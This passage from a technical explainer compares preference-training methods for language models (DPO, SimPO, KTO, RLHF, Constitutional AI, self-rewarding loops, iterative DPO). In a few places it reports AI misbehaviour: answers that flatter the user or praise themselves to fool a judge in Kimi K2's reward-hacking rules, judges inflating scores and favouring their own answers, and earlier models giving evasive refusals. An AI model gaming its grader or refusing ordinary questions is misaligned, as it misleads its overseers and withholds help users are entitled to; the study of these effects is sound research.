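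The lost probability has to go to other answers. Suppose a policy gives the chosen answer 10% of the time, the rejected one 10% and everything else 80%. After the changes in the third row, the chosen answer has 3.7%, the rejected one almost nothing and everything else about 96%. The dataset contains no information about the quality of those other answers. In reinforcement learning, the policy would soon produce some of them and the reward model would score them, though possibly wrongly.

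This problem can be easy to miss in training logs. In the third row, the implicit rewards are −0.1 for the chosen answer and −0.6 for the rejected one, so the margin is positive and the pair counts as correctly ranked. A team should therefore plot the two rewards separately and regularly read new answers from the policy. A fall in the chosen answers' probability doesn't prove that the policy is getting worse, and Lambert writes that the practical effect is not well known. Some variants try to prevent the fall. Cal-DPO adjusts the optimisation, and Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) adds a term that favours the chosen answer, as supervised fine-tuning does.

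### KTO and SimPO

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains on single answers labeled good or bad, so it doesn't need preference pairs, though it still needs a reference model. Training raises the implicit reward of good answers and lowers that of bad ones. It uses a different loss function for each, an idea from prospect theory, which holds that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains.

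A label on a single answer reflects both the quality of the answer and the difficulty of the question. A user may reject the best answer any current model could give to a hard question and approve a mediocre answer to an easy one. Preference pairs avoid this problem because both answers respond to the same prompt.

Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) needs no reference model. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token under the policy, and trains the policy to score the chosen answer above the rejected one by a set margin. Averaging matters because longer answers tend to have lower total log-probabilities. For example, a chosen answer of 100 tokens averaging −1.0 totals −100, while a rejected answer of 50 tokens averaging −1.2 totals −60, so the chosen answer scores higher only if the average is used.

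Removing the reference model, as SimPO does, saves little memory compared with a DPO program that calculates the reference model's log-probabilities once, stores them and unloads the model. This is possible because the reference model never changes, and Lambert says it halves DPO's peak memory. SimPO also has no measure of drift from the starting model, and Lambert warns that methods without a reference model are more sensitive to the learning rate. SimPO's loss still depends on the gap between two answers, so both answers can still become less likely.

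### Comparing the two methods on equal terms

Early comparisons of DPO and PPO gave conflicting results. DPO beat PPO in the original DPO paper by Rafailov and colleagues, but in 2024 Xu and colleagues argued for PPO in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, attribute both results largely to the reward signal. They argue that Rafailov and colleagues' PPO runs used a fairly weak reward model, while one of Xu and colleagues' comparisons used a perfect reward signal, which no learned reward model can provide. Xu and colleagues also found that PPO's results depended on details such as large batches and a slowly updated reference model.

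A fair test must give both methods the same information. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) begin *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* by proving that both methods then arrive at the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and optimisation is exact. Training a reward model can lose information from the human labels but cannot add any, and sampling new answers from the policy adds no human judgements.

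Their experiments contradicted the theory. They trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to summarise Reddit posts. Both methods started from the same model and used the same human preference pairs, settings and DPO loss. In the reward-model version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and DPO trained on the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. When GPT-4o judged the summaries, this version consistently won by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points across datasets of different sizes. Another round of training with the reward model also improved a policy that had already been through DPO on the same human labels.

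This experiment does not separate the effect of the reward model from the effect of the new answers. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) comes closer to doing so. Its method, DP3O, trains an explicit preference model, in this case a reward model, on a fixed set of pairs. It then runs DPO on the same pairs, using the model's estimated probabilities as soft labels mixed with the original labels. The policy writes no new answers for this training.

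The trained policies all used the same starting model (Pythia 2.8B), optimiser, learning rate and batch size. A separate large reward model judged their answers in place of humans. The table shows how often each policy's answers won.

| Method | Against the starting model | Against the dataset's chosen answers | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.6% | 47.9% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 82.7% | 53.2% | 1.55 hours |
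| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 84.3% | 61.1% | 2.67 hours |

DP3O is clearly behind iterative DPO in the second comparison, although Zhang and colleagues describe the two as comparable. Averaged over both comparisons, DP3O closes about half of the gap between DPO and iterative DPO. The rest may come from the new answers in iterative DPO. Softening every label by a fixed amount did worse than plain DPO, so softer labels alone don't explain DP3O's gain. The gain was smaller on larger models, where DP3O raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama-3-8B.

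Some comparisons find no clear advantage for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues' best PPO runs, for example, roughly matched DPO. Lambert judges that, overall, DPO and its variants finish "a hair behind" reinforcement learning but remain common in leading models because they are simple.

### Why a separate reward model might help

Swamy and colleagues argue that a reward model helps because judging a summary is simpler than writing one. The reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from the pairs, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are best under such rules, whereas DPO has to search among all policies. They predicted that the reward model would stop helping when judging was as hard as writing, and tested this in two ways. For two-word summaries, the reward model improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most. When the goal was to match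 the words of a human reference summary, as measured by ROUGE-L, it gave no improvement.

Both results fit the prediction, but each has another possible explanation. A dataset can cover a much larger share of the plausible two-word summaries than of the plausible long ones, so DPO has fewer unseen summaries to get wrong. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model didn't have the reference summaries for new posts, so it may have been too inaccurate to help.

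Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute the closely related explanation that DPO's implicit reward model is less accurate because it has to learn to write correct answers as well as recognise them. They prove that it can separate correct answers from wrong ones while barely learning to produce the correct ones. Suppose correct answers start with a total probability of one in a million. With β at 0.1, the implicit reward model can score every correct answer 0.5 points higher than every wrong one while their total probability grows by a factor of at most exp(0.5 / 0.1), or about 148. The policy would still give a correct answer less than 0.02% of the time.

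Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is thought to be hard. They trained an ordinary reward model and an implicit one, both starting from Pythia-1B, to tell valid routes from invalid ones. The implicit model was right on 99.3% of test pairs and the ordinary one on 98.0%, yet the implicit model couldn't produce a single valid route. This is evidence against the idea that having to write makes a model worse at judging, but it doesn't rule out Swamy and colleagues' broader claim about natural language, where simple rules may be easier to learn from limited data.

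Razin and colleagues' explanation is that implicit reward models depend more on an answer's exact wording than ordinary reward models do. An ordinary reward model scores its internal representation of the whole answer, and answers with similar meanings often have similar representations. An implicit reward model adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's particular tokens, so training it to prefer one answer may not raise the reward of a paraphrase, and may even lower it.

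Researchers trained ordinary and implicit reward models on the same preference pairs with the same loss, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The ordinary reward models were usually more accurate on new pairs from the same dataset and on paraphrased or translated pairs. On mathematics and code, the implicit models did as well or better. The implicit models' weakness is therefore specific to changes in wording, which matter in training because a policy's wording shifts as it learns.

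Implicit reward models may also memorise noise more easily than ordinary ones. When Zhang and colleagues flipped labels at random, an implicit model could memorise all of them, while an ordinary reward model built from the same network did no better than chance. Ordinary reward models can still overfit, as InstructGPT's did at first.

### When direct training has the advantage

A reward model can also lose information that DPO would have kept. Shi and colleagues worked out which method performs better when one of the models is too limited to represent what it should learn, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation.

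| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | Equal | DPO is as good or better |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is as good or better | Either can win |

When only the reward model is too limited to capture the true reward, reinforcement learning reproduces its mistakes, while DPO can still fit the preferences directly. When only the policy is limited, reinforcement learning finds the best available policy under the true reward, while DPO may produce a worse one. If both models are limited in exactly the same way, the two methods perform equally well, and DPO on newly generated answers can sometimes outperform both.

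Shi and colleagues tested these cases with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, using another GPT-2 model as the true reward. They weakened a reward model by training only its last layers and a policy by freezing half of its layers. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was weak, and online DPO won when only the reward model was weak. The models are small, and the "strong" reward model was the true reward, so the tests confirm the theory's predictions about which method does better but don't show how often each case arises in practice.

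They think the case that favours RLHF is more common. A reward model scores a finished answer, but a policy has to account at every token for all the ways the answer might continue, which is a more complicated function to learn from the same pairs.

They also prove that this can make DPO need more data. Suppose people's choices depend on only *k* of an answer's *d* features. In a simplified task with two-token answers, the reward model's error scales as *k* log *d* / *n*, where *n* is the number of pairs, while DPO's scales as *d* / *n*. With 50 relevant features out of 1,000, a proportion in line with a measurement they cite, the reward model would need about a third as many pairs as DPO, ignoring constants.

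However, achieving this rate requires a search over subsets of features, which is impractical for large models. The paper proves a weaker guarantee for a practical substitute, and this is worse than DPO's own guarantee in the range where DPO's limit applies. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem. With 1,000 to 9,000 real preference pairs, ordinary reward models were more accurate than DPO's implicit ones, especially with fewer pairs.

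Very noisy labels can reverse the ranking. When Zhang and colleagues flipped each label with 45% probability, three rounds of iterative DPO produced a policy that beat its starting model only 17% of the time. DPO on the fixed pairs won 52% of the time, and DP3O won 54%. The reward model had learned little from such noisy labels, and each round trained on its predicted preferences as if they were certain. With a 30% flip probability, iterative DPO still beat plain DPO but fell behind DP3O.

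A team can check whether a reward model is likely to help before running reinforcement learning. It can train a reward model and a DPO policy on the same pairs, then compare how accurately the reward model and the policy's implicit rewards rank held-out pairs, including some with paraphrased responses and some with responses generated by the policy. If the two are equally accurate, a separate reward model would add little. If the reward model is clearly better, the team can use its probabilities as soft labels for DPO before trying reinforcement learning. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, this took 0.6 hours longer than plain DPO.

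## Letting the model criticise and grade its own answers

A model that can follow instructions can also judge answers when asked, including its own. This costs little money and is one of the few options for a developer whose model is already the best judge available. Training can use self-judgement in three ways. The model can rewrite an answer and learn to imitate the new version. It can choose between two of its own answers, which produces a preference pair. Or it can score answers during reinforcement learning, in place of a separate reward model.

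A model's mistakes in judging its own answers do less damage when it criticises and rewrites the answers than when it chooses between them or scores them. Training on rewrites uses only the new text, which can be better than the original even if the criticism was poor. A wrong choice or score goes straight into the training signal.

### Constitutional AI: revising, then choosing

In Constitutional AI, the model first rewrites its answers and then chooses between answers. Bai and colleagues wanted to make a helpful model harmless without human labels for harmful answers. They began with a model they had already trained with RLHF to be helpful, and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of these prompts, and a language model generated another 140,335.

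In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The program then prompts the model to identify what is harmful about its answer, and the model replies that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When prompted to rewrite the answer, the model advises against hacking. The program ran this critique and revision four times for each user request, using one of 16 written principles picked at random each time. A pretrained model then learned to imitate the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

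The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Later revisions kept improving on harmlessness, as scored by a reward model trained on human labels, but their helpfulness scores fell. Adding more principles made the revisions more varied but did not raise their harmlessness scores.

The criticism itself may have contributed little. When Bai and colleagues asked for a rewrite without a critique, small models did worse, but large ones did nearly as well. The largest model's criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated. *Reward Engine* (2026), a paper on rewards for agents that use tools, cites later evidence that just asking a model again can account for gains credited to critique. A team should therefore compare self-critique with a plain request to try again.

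In the second stage, the model trained on revisions wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. Another language model was given both answers and one of 16 principles for comparing them, and its probabilities for the two options became a soft label. This judge was usually a pretrained model rather than the policy, so the method is self-judgement only in a loose sense. When the judge reasoned in words first, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and the policy learned to give more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% reduced this problem.

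A reward model was then trained on 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and the rest of the training followed ordinary RLHF. People wrote the principles and about a quarter of the harmful prompts, and they supplied all the helpfulness labels, including those used to train the starting model.

Crowdworkers judged the finished model more harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison somewhat favoured the finished model, though, because the human labels were collected when crowdworkers tended to reward evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the final tests, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to prefer the answer that engaged with the question when two answers were equally harmless. Some of the gain may therefore come from a better description of what Anthropic wanted. That is still an advantage of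 written principles, because a team can rewrite them much faster than it can collect new labels.

With too much training, the model became harsh towards users or added stock reassurances to most of its answers, such as telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues reduced this behaviour by rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction.

### Self-rewarding models, round by round

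Constitutional AI froze its reward model before reinforcement learning began. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) instead used the policy to grade its own answers, so that its answers and its grading could improve together.

The first round was supervised training of Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. The team made the scoring examples by having a model assess answers that people had already ranked, then keeping the assessments whose scores matched the human ranking.

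In the second round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and gave each one three scores out of 5. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair, unless they tied. DPO on 3,964 such pairs produced the next model, which made 6,942 pairs for the third round.

| | Round 1 (supervised) | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
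| Agreement with human rankings, per pair | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Answer length compared with round 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| MT-Bench: maths, code and reasoning (out of 10) | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench: other subjects (out of 10) | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The model became a slightly better judge without any new examples of judging, but most of its skill came from people. Before it trained on the scoring examples, it agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time. Those examples raised agreement by 13.6 percentage points, and two rounds of self-training then added 3.0.

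The win rates are hard to interpret because the answers became much longer, and GPT-4 may rate long answers higher. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote each answer, and they too preferred those from later rounds. The GSM8K score fell, so the model may have learned to present its knowledge better without getting better at maths.

Despite its name, the loop also relied on two other models. Llama 2-Chat wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2 compared successive versions of the policy during each DPO run to decide when to stop.

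### A judge of the judge

DPO in this loop trains the model to answer, so its judging improves only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) also trained the model to judge. The model, which started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, wrote seven answers to each prompt and scored each answer 11 times. For the answer whose scores varied most, the model then compared pairs of its written judgements and chose which was more accurate. DPO trained it on both the pairs of answers and the pairs of judgements.

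The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The original model scored 22.9%, and supervised training on judging examples raised this to 25.5%.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| With a judge of the judge | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |

The extra judge contributed about 4 of the 16.5 points gained overall. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder questions, the method with the extra judge scored 29.1% after four rounds against 27.3% for plain self-rewarding, a difference within the margin of error.

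The evidence that the model became a better judge is weaker. On 170 pairs labelled by GPT-4, the final model agreed with the label 57.4% of the time and the original model 56.0%. With so few pairs, the standard error of each figure is almost 4 percentage points.

The judge of the judge also developed a strong bias towards higher scores. When two judgements gave different scores, it chose the higher one 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. The judge learned from these choices, and its average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, partly because of such biases. The extra layer of judgement had not solved the problem, because the same model did all the judging.

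### Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used self-grading to train Kimi K2, a large production model. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in which programs check answers on tasks such as maths and code, while the model grades its own answers on tasks such as creative writing. The model compares these answers in pairs against several rubrics, and the resulting ranking determines the reward.

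The core rubrics cover clarity, natural conversation and an objective tone. Moonshot's data team wrote others for particular kinds of request. Two further rules, meant to prevent reward hacking, forbid an answer from opening with praise for the user or the question and from explaining why it is a good answer. The second rule is included because such self-evaluations can fool a judge.

Moonshot first trained K2 to judge answers using a mixture of public and private preference datasets. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating the critic with the policy's latest answers to the checkable tasks. These updates keep the critic current as the policy changes and tie its judgement partly to facts outside the model.

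Moonshot's argument depends on this training carrying over to tasks without a checker. That is plausible for skills such as noticing a contradiction, which matter in essays as well as proofs. But a model can't learn from a maths checker whether a condolence letter is too formal, so it has to learn that from the rubrics and preference data. K2 did well on creative writing benchmarks, but those results reflect its whole training and don't show how much self-grading contributed.

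The K2 report acknowledges that the model may sound too certain about ambiguous questions, because its grading rules penalise hedging and reward a single clear recommendation. InstructGPT, by contrast, tended to hedge too much.

*DeepSeek-V4 trains with novel routing and reward methods*, an automated news summary from PulseAugur, reports that DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese model from 2026, also grades its own answers on complex tasks, acting as a generative reward model. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, reports that this replaces scalar reward models on tasks that are hard to check. Kili says DeepSeek therefore needs less human annotation, but still needs evaluation data based on rubrics. Kili has a commercial interest in saying that such data is still needed, though the claim matches Moonshot's experience.

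### The generation-verification gap

A model can learn from its own grades, even without new information from outside, because its first answer isn't always its best. If it can grade its better answers higher, training can make such answers more common.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the **generation-verification gap**:

gap = average quality after selecting or reweighting answers by their grades − average quality before

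Suppose a model answers a question correctly on 40% of single tries, and it makes four independent tries. The chance that at least one is right is 87% (1 − 0.6⁴). If its grader picks a right answer 80% of the time when there is one, the selected answer is right about 70% of the time (0.87 × 0.80), compared with 40% for an answer picked at random. If the model then learns to imitate the selected answers perfectly, it will be right on about 70% of single tries.

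The example assumes that every question is equally hard for the model. If the model instead always gets the same 40% of questions right and the rest wrong, its four answers to any question will be all right or all wrong. Even a perfect grader could not improve on a single try, so the gap would be zero.

Real gaps are usually much smaller than 30 points. Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models of several sizes and compared ways of grading them. On maths problems, the smallest models had almost no gap, although they got some answers right. When the models reasoned before giving a score, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew with pretraining computation.

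Trivia questions produced almost no gap for any model. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of them correctly, and using its own grades to choose among its answers raised this by less than one percentage point. A model that can't reliably give the date a treaty was signed usually can't identify the right date among its guesses either.

To benefit from grading its own answers, a model must be able to check them, even on tasks where checking is easier in principle than solving. Checking a completed Sudoku grid, for example, is much easier than filling one in, but only the largest models benefited from self-grading on small four-by-four puzzles. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and self-grading raised this by 17 points, while the smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing.

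Combining different kinds of grading can widen the gap a little. Song and colleagues asked Qwen-2 72B for a right-or-wrong verdict in two ways and for a score out of 10. Each method alone gave a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points, while keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.7 points.

### Blind spots and self-preference

The main objection to self-grading is that a model's answers and its grades come from the same parameters, so a false belief can affect both. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a simple case, in which an answer's reward is the log-probability that the model already gives it. With the current model as the reference for the KL penalty, the formula for the best policy becomes

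new probability = (old probability)^(1 + 1/β) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model gives them 60% and 40% of the time, and β is 1. Each round squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the first answer rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. This happens whether or not the first answer is correct. Self-training of this kind helps on questions where the model already leans the right way and hurts on the others.

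*ConsistRM* (2026) trains on agreement between several outputs, which carries a similar risk. With two possible answers, the majority of five outputs is right 68% of the time if the model is right 60% of the time, but only 32% of the time if the model is right 40% of the time. A judge that reasons about the answers can do better, but only if its reasoning uses information that the first attempt didn't.

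Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher, relative to other models' answers, than people do. If the policy wrote every answer in a comparison and the bias raises all their scores equally, it doesn't change which one wins. The bias matters when the data also include answers from people or stronger models, because the policy may then learn to reject answers better than its own.

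Overly generous grades are also a problem because the scores don't show which answer is best when several get full marks. Song and colleagues' models gave their own answers 10 out of 10 more often than any other score. This doesn't prove self-preference, because the models scored only their own answers in that test.

A team can measure self-preference like other consistent biases, by having people judge some of the pairs that the policy judges. Each pair should contain one answer from the policy and one from another model, similar in length and formatting, and the people shouldn't know which model wrote which.

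### Rising length and shrinking variety

Self-graded answers tend to get longer, as Yuan and colleagues' did. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* controls this by pairing the shortest of the answers with nearly the highest score, as the chosen answer, with the longest of those with nearly the lowest score, as the rejected one.

In the fourth round of plain self-rewarding, answers were an eighth shorter with a strong version of this rule than without it. The raw win rate fell from 36.1% to 32.0%, but the win rate adjusted for length rose from 34.7% to 35.8%, so part of the raw win rate had come from length alone. Moonshot controlled length by setting a token limit for each type of task and penalising answers that exceeded it.

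The variety of a model's answers can fall even while accuracy rises. Song and colleagues trained models for several rounds on answers that the models had graded as correct. The models became more likely to succeed within a few tries but less likely to succeed within many, probably because they failed to recognise rare correct answers when grading, so training removed those answers.

In an extreme case, a model might start with a 40% chance of answering each question correctly on any try, and end up always right on 70% of questions and always wrong on the rest. Its single-try accuracy rises from 40% to 70%, but its chance of finding a right answer within ten tries falls from 99% to 70%. Further self-grading can't help, because the model no longer gives a mix of right and wrong answers to any question.

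In Song and colleagues' experiments, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Some of the early improvement came from the models learning the required answer format, which isn't evidence of better reasoning.

Other loops get worse instead of levelling off. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a version of Llama-3-8B trained on its own judgements had win rates of 20.3%, 21.8% and 16.9% over three rounds. The researchers suspect that using the same prompts in every round contributed to the fall.

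### What outside anchors add

The usual reply to these objections is that self-grading works if the grades are checked against something outside the model. The clearest example is a program that checks answers, because it can show that a grade is wrong even when the model is completely confident in it.

Human labels can do the same on tasks without a checker, and a few may be enough. Song and colleagues point out that a small labelled set can show how much weight to give the model's grades. If the grades are worse than random, the weight can be negative, so that training favours the answers the model graded low. But a single weight can't correct a grader that is reliable on some topics and wrong on others. Labels can also improve the grader, as the ranked answers did for Yuan and colleagues. By contrast, the *RLTHF* run without human labels hardly improved in five cycles.

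A stronger model is another possible anchor. Song and colleagues found that grading by a larger model widened the gap. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) describes purely self-driven signals as often unstable. Its method gives a small model one answer from a stronger teacher to compare its own answers with. This uses the teacher less than having it grade every answer would.

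Written principles are a weaker check on the model's grading because the model interprets them itself. The model can use them to rank honesty above politeness, but not to work out which of two dates is correct.

An outside source of feedback can also be wrong. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* tried replacing the self-judge with Starling-RM-34B, a strong separate reward model. After the first round, the win rate was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% using the self-judge, perhaps because Starling favoured long answers. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), which trains a critic and a policy together using one external reward model, warns that both can inherit that model's flaws.

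A team also has to decide whether to keep updating the grader. Moonshot's critic changes along with the policy, which keeps it current but makes its standards harder to track. *Reward Engine* instead freezes the reward while it is in use. Before that, it tests the reward against counterexamples and accepts a repair only if the reward still handles the earlier cases correctly. A team with a changing critic could similarly test it on a fixed set of human-labelled pairs after every update.

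The best-of-n test described earlier measures the generation-verification gap directly if the policy scores its own answers. The test needs prompts with known answers or human judgements, and the team should report each type of task separately, since a good result on maths can hide a gap of zero on factual questions. More self-grading is unlikely to help on tasks where the gap is near zero, and the team would do better to spend its money on labels or a checker for them.

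## Collecting new answers from the current model

A preference dataset contains answers collected before training began. Training changes what the policy writes, so after a while nobody has judged most of its answers. If other models wrote the dataset, its answers can differ from the policy's from the start. *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured this mismatch for Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The model gave the tokens of its own answers a typical probability of 76%, compared with 32% for the chosen answers and 15% for the rejected answers in UltraFeedback, a public dataset written by several models. Much of DPO training on UltraFeedback therefore adjusts the probabilities of text that this model would rarely write.

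A team can instead sample new answers from the policy and judge those. Researchers call training online if it keeps collecting new answers this way and offline if it uses a fixed dataset.

### How much a dataset has to cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analyse the problem in terms of coverage, a measure of how well a dataset represents the answers that a policy might give. Suppose the reference model wrote the answers in the dataset. The dataset covers a policy with constant *C* if, for every prompt and every answer,

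probability under the policy / probability under the reference model ≤ *C*

If the reference model gives an answer once in 1,000 tries and a policy gives it half the time, *C* must be at least 500. If the reference model never gives the answer, no *C* is large enough.

Global coverage means one value of *C* works for every policy training could reach. Local coverage requires this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Song, Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO, which learn only from the gap between paired answers, need global coverage to guarantee a good policy. Reinforcement learning with a reward model needs only local coverage.

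The earlier example, where the best policy gave two answers 73% and 27% of the time, helps show why if we add a third answer that the reference model never gives. A policy that gives the three answers 36.5%, 13.5% and 50% of the time has the same DPO loss as the best policy, because the first answer is still 2.7 times as likely as the second. Yet half of its output is an answer that doesn't appear in the dataset. The proof shows that even if DPO's implicit rewards are almost exactly right for the first two answers, the policy can still give the third some probability, which makes the KL divergence from the reference model infinite.

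Reinforcement learning samples from the policy, so it would soon produce the third answer and subtract a KL penalty for it. The best policy under the reward model must also do at least as well as the reference model, which pays no penalty. Its own penalty therefore can't exceed the reward it gains. If all scores lie between −*R* and *R*, the gain is at most 2*R*, which gives

KL(policy, reference) ≤ 2*R* / β

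With scores between −1 and 1 and β at 0.1, the limit is 20 nats.

These are worst-case results. A real language model gives every possible answer a nonzero probability, so *C* is always finite, but it can be extremely large, and even the local *C* can grow exponentially with the KL limit. Neural networks also generalise, which lets DPO find good answers that the dataset lacks. Suppose the reference model gives a rude, a neutral and a polite answer with equal probability, and the dataset only compares the rude and neutral answers, marking the neutral one as better. If the policy can only adjust how much it favours politeness, an update might change the probabilities to 9%, 24% and 67%. The neutral answer has become less likely even though the dataset favours it, but the policy is better if people do like politeness. Without this kind of generalisation, the lost probability could go to a bad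 answer instead.

New answers can help even if nobody judges them. HyPO, a method from Song, Swamy and colleagues, runs DPO on fixed pairs and samples from the current model only to estimate and penalise the KL divergence. With a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained to summarise Reddit posts, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% according to GPT-4 and a KL divergence of 49 nats, compared with 44.4% and 69 nats for plain DPO. HyPO's win rates were still lower than published results for PPO.

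### Online and offline training with the same labels

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) investigated why online training worked better. Most of the models had only 770 million parameters, so the results are now partly of historical interest, but the experiments were unusually well controlled. An 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for human judgement and relabelled four public datasets. Offline training ran IPO directly on these pairs. Online training first used the pairs to train a small preference model, then ran the same IPO loss on new answers that this model compared, so both versions relied on the same labels. Tang and colleagues compared the policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, so that neither could score higher just by moving further from it.

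Online training generally did better at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, even though only the offline runs included a search for good settings.

Tang and colleagues tested whether better coverage explains the advantage of online training. They saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy offline on these pairs in random order. This policy saw the same answers as the online one, but on three of the four datasets it did little better than with the original data. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, and shuffling them slightly did no harm. With this loss, the pairs seem to help most if the policy trains on them while it still writes similar answers.

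Higher-quality answers didn't make offline training as effective as online training either. When both answers in each pair came from the final model produced by online training, offline training barely improved the starting model, even though those answers were much better than its own. Results were better when at least one answer came from the starting model. A team that can collect only one batch of pairs should therefore generate the answers with the model it is about to train, even if a stronger model is available.

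The offline policies ranked the fixed pairs with 60% to 70% accuracy, while the online policies scored below 50%. But the offline policies wrote worse answers, so accuracy on fixed pairs is a poor way to choose between trained policies.

Coverage mattered more when training imitated the better answer in each pair. With that loss, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. Larger policies also benefited more from the shuffled data on two of three tasks.

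### Iterative DPO, step by step

Generating and judging new answers at every training step is expensive. Iterative DPO does it in batches:

1. Sample several answers from the current policy to each of a new set of prompts.
2. Have people, an AI judge or a reward model judge the answers.
3. For each prompt, pair one of the best answers with a worse one.
4. Run DPO on the new pairs.
5. Make the updated policy the new reference model.
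6. Return to the first step with new prompts.

Some versions skip step 5 and keep the original reference model. Resetting it after each round weakens the restraint on drift, because each round's penalty starts again from zero. In the example with two answers, one exact round with β at 1 raises the probability of the better answer from 50% to 73%. With resets, a second round raises it to 88% and a third to 95%. The KL divergence from the original model grows from 0.11 to 0.33 and then 0.50 nats. Three such rounds produce the same policy as one round with β at 1/3. A team that resets the reference should also track the KL divergence from the model it started with.

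### More rounds and longer answers

Shen and colleagues tested the components of iterative DPO separately, first in a single round with 60,000 pairs. The judge was GPT-4 in the first row of the table and PairRM, a small model that compares two answers, in the other rows. The results are from AlpacaEval 2, and length is in characters.

| Prompts | Answers | Judge | Length-adjusted win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
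|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 20.4% | 16.5% | 1,664 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | PairRM | 20.8% | 16.4% | 1,623 |
| UltraFeedback | The policy's own | PairRM | 23.7% | 25.2% | 2,198 |
| Generated from UltraFeedback's | The policy's own | PairRM | 26.0% | 28.2% | 2,130 |

Changing the judge made almost no difference. Switching to the policy's own answers raised the raw win rate by nearly nine points, but the answers became 35% longer, and the gain was only three points after adjusting for length.

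The team then split the same total number of pairs into different numbers of rounds. Many small rounds gave a higher peak and steadier training than a few large ones, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding that pairs are most useful when fresh. Even smaller rounds helped only marginally, so the team settled on 20,000 pairs per round.

Answers grew even longer over the rounds. Shen and colleagues suspect this happened because a policy's own answers are similar to each other and therefore hard to rank. The chosen and rejected answers had an average similarity of 0.86 when the policy wrote both, compared with 0.64 in UltraFeedback. When two answers are nearly equal in quality, a judge's slight bias toward longer answers could decide the label.

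Their modified loss weights each pair partly by how probable each answer is under the reference model. At the start of a round, ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. Suppose the chosen answer is short and has a log-probability of −100, while the rejected one is long and has −120. With β at 0.1 and the strength of the new term at 0.25, the pair's weight rises to 0.62. If the long answer had been chosen instead, the weight would fall to 0.38. Longer answers usually have lower log-probabilities, so the loss tends to give more weight to pairs in which the shorter answer was chosen. A second term trains the model to imitate the chosen answers, to keep their probability from falling.

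With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this method reached a length-adjusted win rate of 46.2%, compared with 38.8% for SPPO, another iterative method, and its answers were slightly shorter. The two methods tied on Arena-Hard. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the team reported whichever round scored best on Arena-Hard.

### Rounds in Llama 2 and Llama 3

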